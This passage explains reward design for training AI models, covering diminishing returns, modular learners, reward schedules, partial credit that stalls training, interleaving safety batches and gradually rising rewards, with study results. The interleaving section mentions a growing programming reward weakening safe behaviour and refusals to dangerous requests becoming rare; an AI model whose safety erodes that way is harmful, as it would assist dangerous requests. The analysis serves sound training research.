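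Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that the models were continuing the pattern of their own earlier answers, and that their original training had simply added rewards together. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each model ten times on each task. Some runs succeeded, but they don't report failure rates. The results show that describing diminishing returns to a model may not be enough, even with an explicit hint to balance the goals. Neither model was trained on these rewards, so the experiment doesn't test whether such training would work.

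Diminishing returns are also hard to apply to the usual reward for language models. If an answer earns either 0 or 1, a logarithmic or square-root curve still produces only two values, so it only changes the reward's scale. The developer would have to apply the curve to a combined score, such as the share of problems solved in a batch, and would still have to choose its shape.

### Separate learners for separate needs

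Zack Dulberg and colleagues (2023), in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds*, simulated agents that had to keep several bodily variables at healthy levels. They compared agents that learned from a single combined reward with agents that had a separate learning module for each variable and chose actions by adding up the modules' value estimates. The modular agents explored more, without any bonus for exploring, and coped better when their surroundings changed or the number of variables grew.

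A module for water keeps learning about water even while the agent is looking for food, which should reduce the information loss that kept the farm program picking apples. But reward magnitude still matters. If the food reward becomes ten times as large, the food module's estimates grow too, and that module can override the others unless the designer puts all the modules on a common scale.

In a related approach, some language-model developers train specialists on different rewards and then merge them into one model. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) cites a recent example. Separate training keeps the rewards from competing at first, but the developer still has to decide how much each specialist counts in the merged model, and several training runs take more compute than one.

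### Changing the type of reward on a schedule

Developers can also begin with a forgiving reward and move gradually to a strict one. Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics for 200 steps. One reward depended on whether the answer was right, with a small bonus for correct format. Another gave credit for near-misses, fluency and signs of careful reasoning. Two schedules moved from one reward to the other between steps 50 and 150, in opposite directions.

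The model solved 40 per cent of the test problems with the strict reward, 28 per cent with the forgiving one and 33 per cent with each schedule. These results give little support to Sahoo's claim in the abstract that the schedules made learning faster and more stable. Each version was run only once and tested on 100 problems, so even the gap between 40 and 33 per cent could be due to chance.

Partial credit can also stall training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved in a simplified setting that answers with a mediocre reward can attract a policy and hold it for an arbitrarily long time. In the simplest case, the pull towards an answer is its probability multiplied by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose a model gives wrong answers 49 per cent of the time (reward 0), half-right ones 50 per cent (reward 0.5) and fully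 right ones 1 per cent (reward 1). The average reward is 0.26. The pull is 0.12 towards the half-right answer and 0.0074 towards the fully right one, so training strengthens the half-right answer about 16 times as fast. A trainer who later withdraws partial credit may still find very few right answers to reinforce.

### Mixing other objectives into training

Interleaving means alternating between objectives during training instead of finishing one before starting the next. If a growing reward for programming begins to weaken safe behaviour, regular batches of safety problems produce updates that favour safe behaviour. The models that did poorly on simulated apps after training on mathematics had learned the two tasks one after the other, which interleaving is meant to avoid. But that experiment had no interleaved group, and direct evidence that interleaving counteracts a rising reward is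 lacking.

Interleaving should begin before the other reward has taken over, because training can only reinforce behaviour that still occurs. If refusals have dropped to one in a thousand answers to dangerous requests, fewer than 1 per cent of groups of eight answers will contain a refusal.

Interleaving requires a moderate amount of extra training. If a tenth of all training goes to safety problems, total training must increase by about 11 per cent for the main task to get the same amount of practice. Interleaving does not help with objectives that nobody thought to include, whereas a KL penalty partly protects them by limiting every kind of change.

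### What rising rewards are good for

Rising rewards can also improve learning. Lee and colleagues trained programs on 30 Atari games and increased all rewards by 2 per cent every 100,000 steps, which made them about seven times as large by the end. This raised the average score from 219.5 to 244.8, on a scale where a human player scores 100. On the eight robot tasks, the combined score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 68.6 with constant rewards, 81.3 with 2 per cent growth and 46.6 with 10 per cent growth.

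The programs learned from a store of past experience in which old rewards kept their original size. Rising rewards therefore gave more weight to recent experience, which came from a better policy. Raising the learning rate on the same schedule lowered the combined score to 59.2, so larger updates alone do not explain the benefit. Rising rewards also kept more of the network's units active, but other methods that were better at this did not consistently improve performance.

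Language models usually learn from fresh answers instead of a store, so these results may not apply to them. *ToolRL* offers more relevant evidence, because it compared a gradual rise in one reward's relative weight with a sudden one. Every model earned rewards for correct tool calls and for correct format. The table shows overall accuracy on a test of tool use:

| Weight of correctness relative to format | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B |
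|---|---|---|---|
| High throughout | 46.2% | 53.0% | 44.1% |
| Equal maximum rewards throughout | 39.5% | 51.8% | 42.5% |
| Raised suddenly after 30 steps | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.3% |
| Raised gradually | 45.7% | 53.8% | 46.9% |

The gradual rise outperformed the sudden one in all three models and a constant high weight in two. The smallest model recognised unsuitable tools 57 per cent of the time after the gradual rise, about as often as with a constant high weight, but only 11 per cent after the sudden rise. The gradual rise therefore did not make this model call tools more indiscriminately than a constant high weight did.

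The comparison does not isolate the effect of gradualness, because the two schedules started from different ratios and changed them by different amounts. The sudden change multiplied the importance of correctness relative to format by six, and the gradual one by only three. Still, the comparison is among the closest tests of the hypothesis in language models, and it shows no sign that a gradual rise is especially harmful.

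A developer who wants these benefits can raise all rewards together, keep the agent exploring and cap the rewards at a fixed level. Lee and colleagues themselves warn that prolonged reward growth can destabilise training, and suggest that rewards may need to level off.
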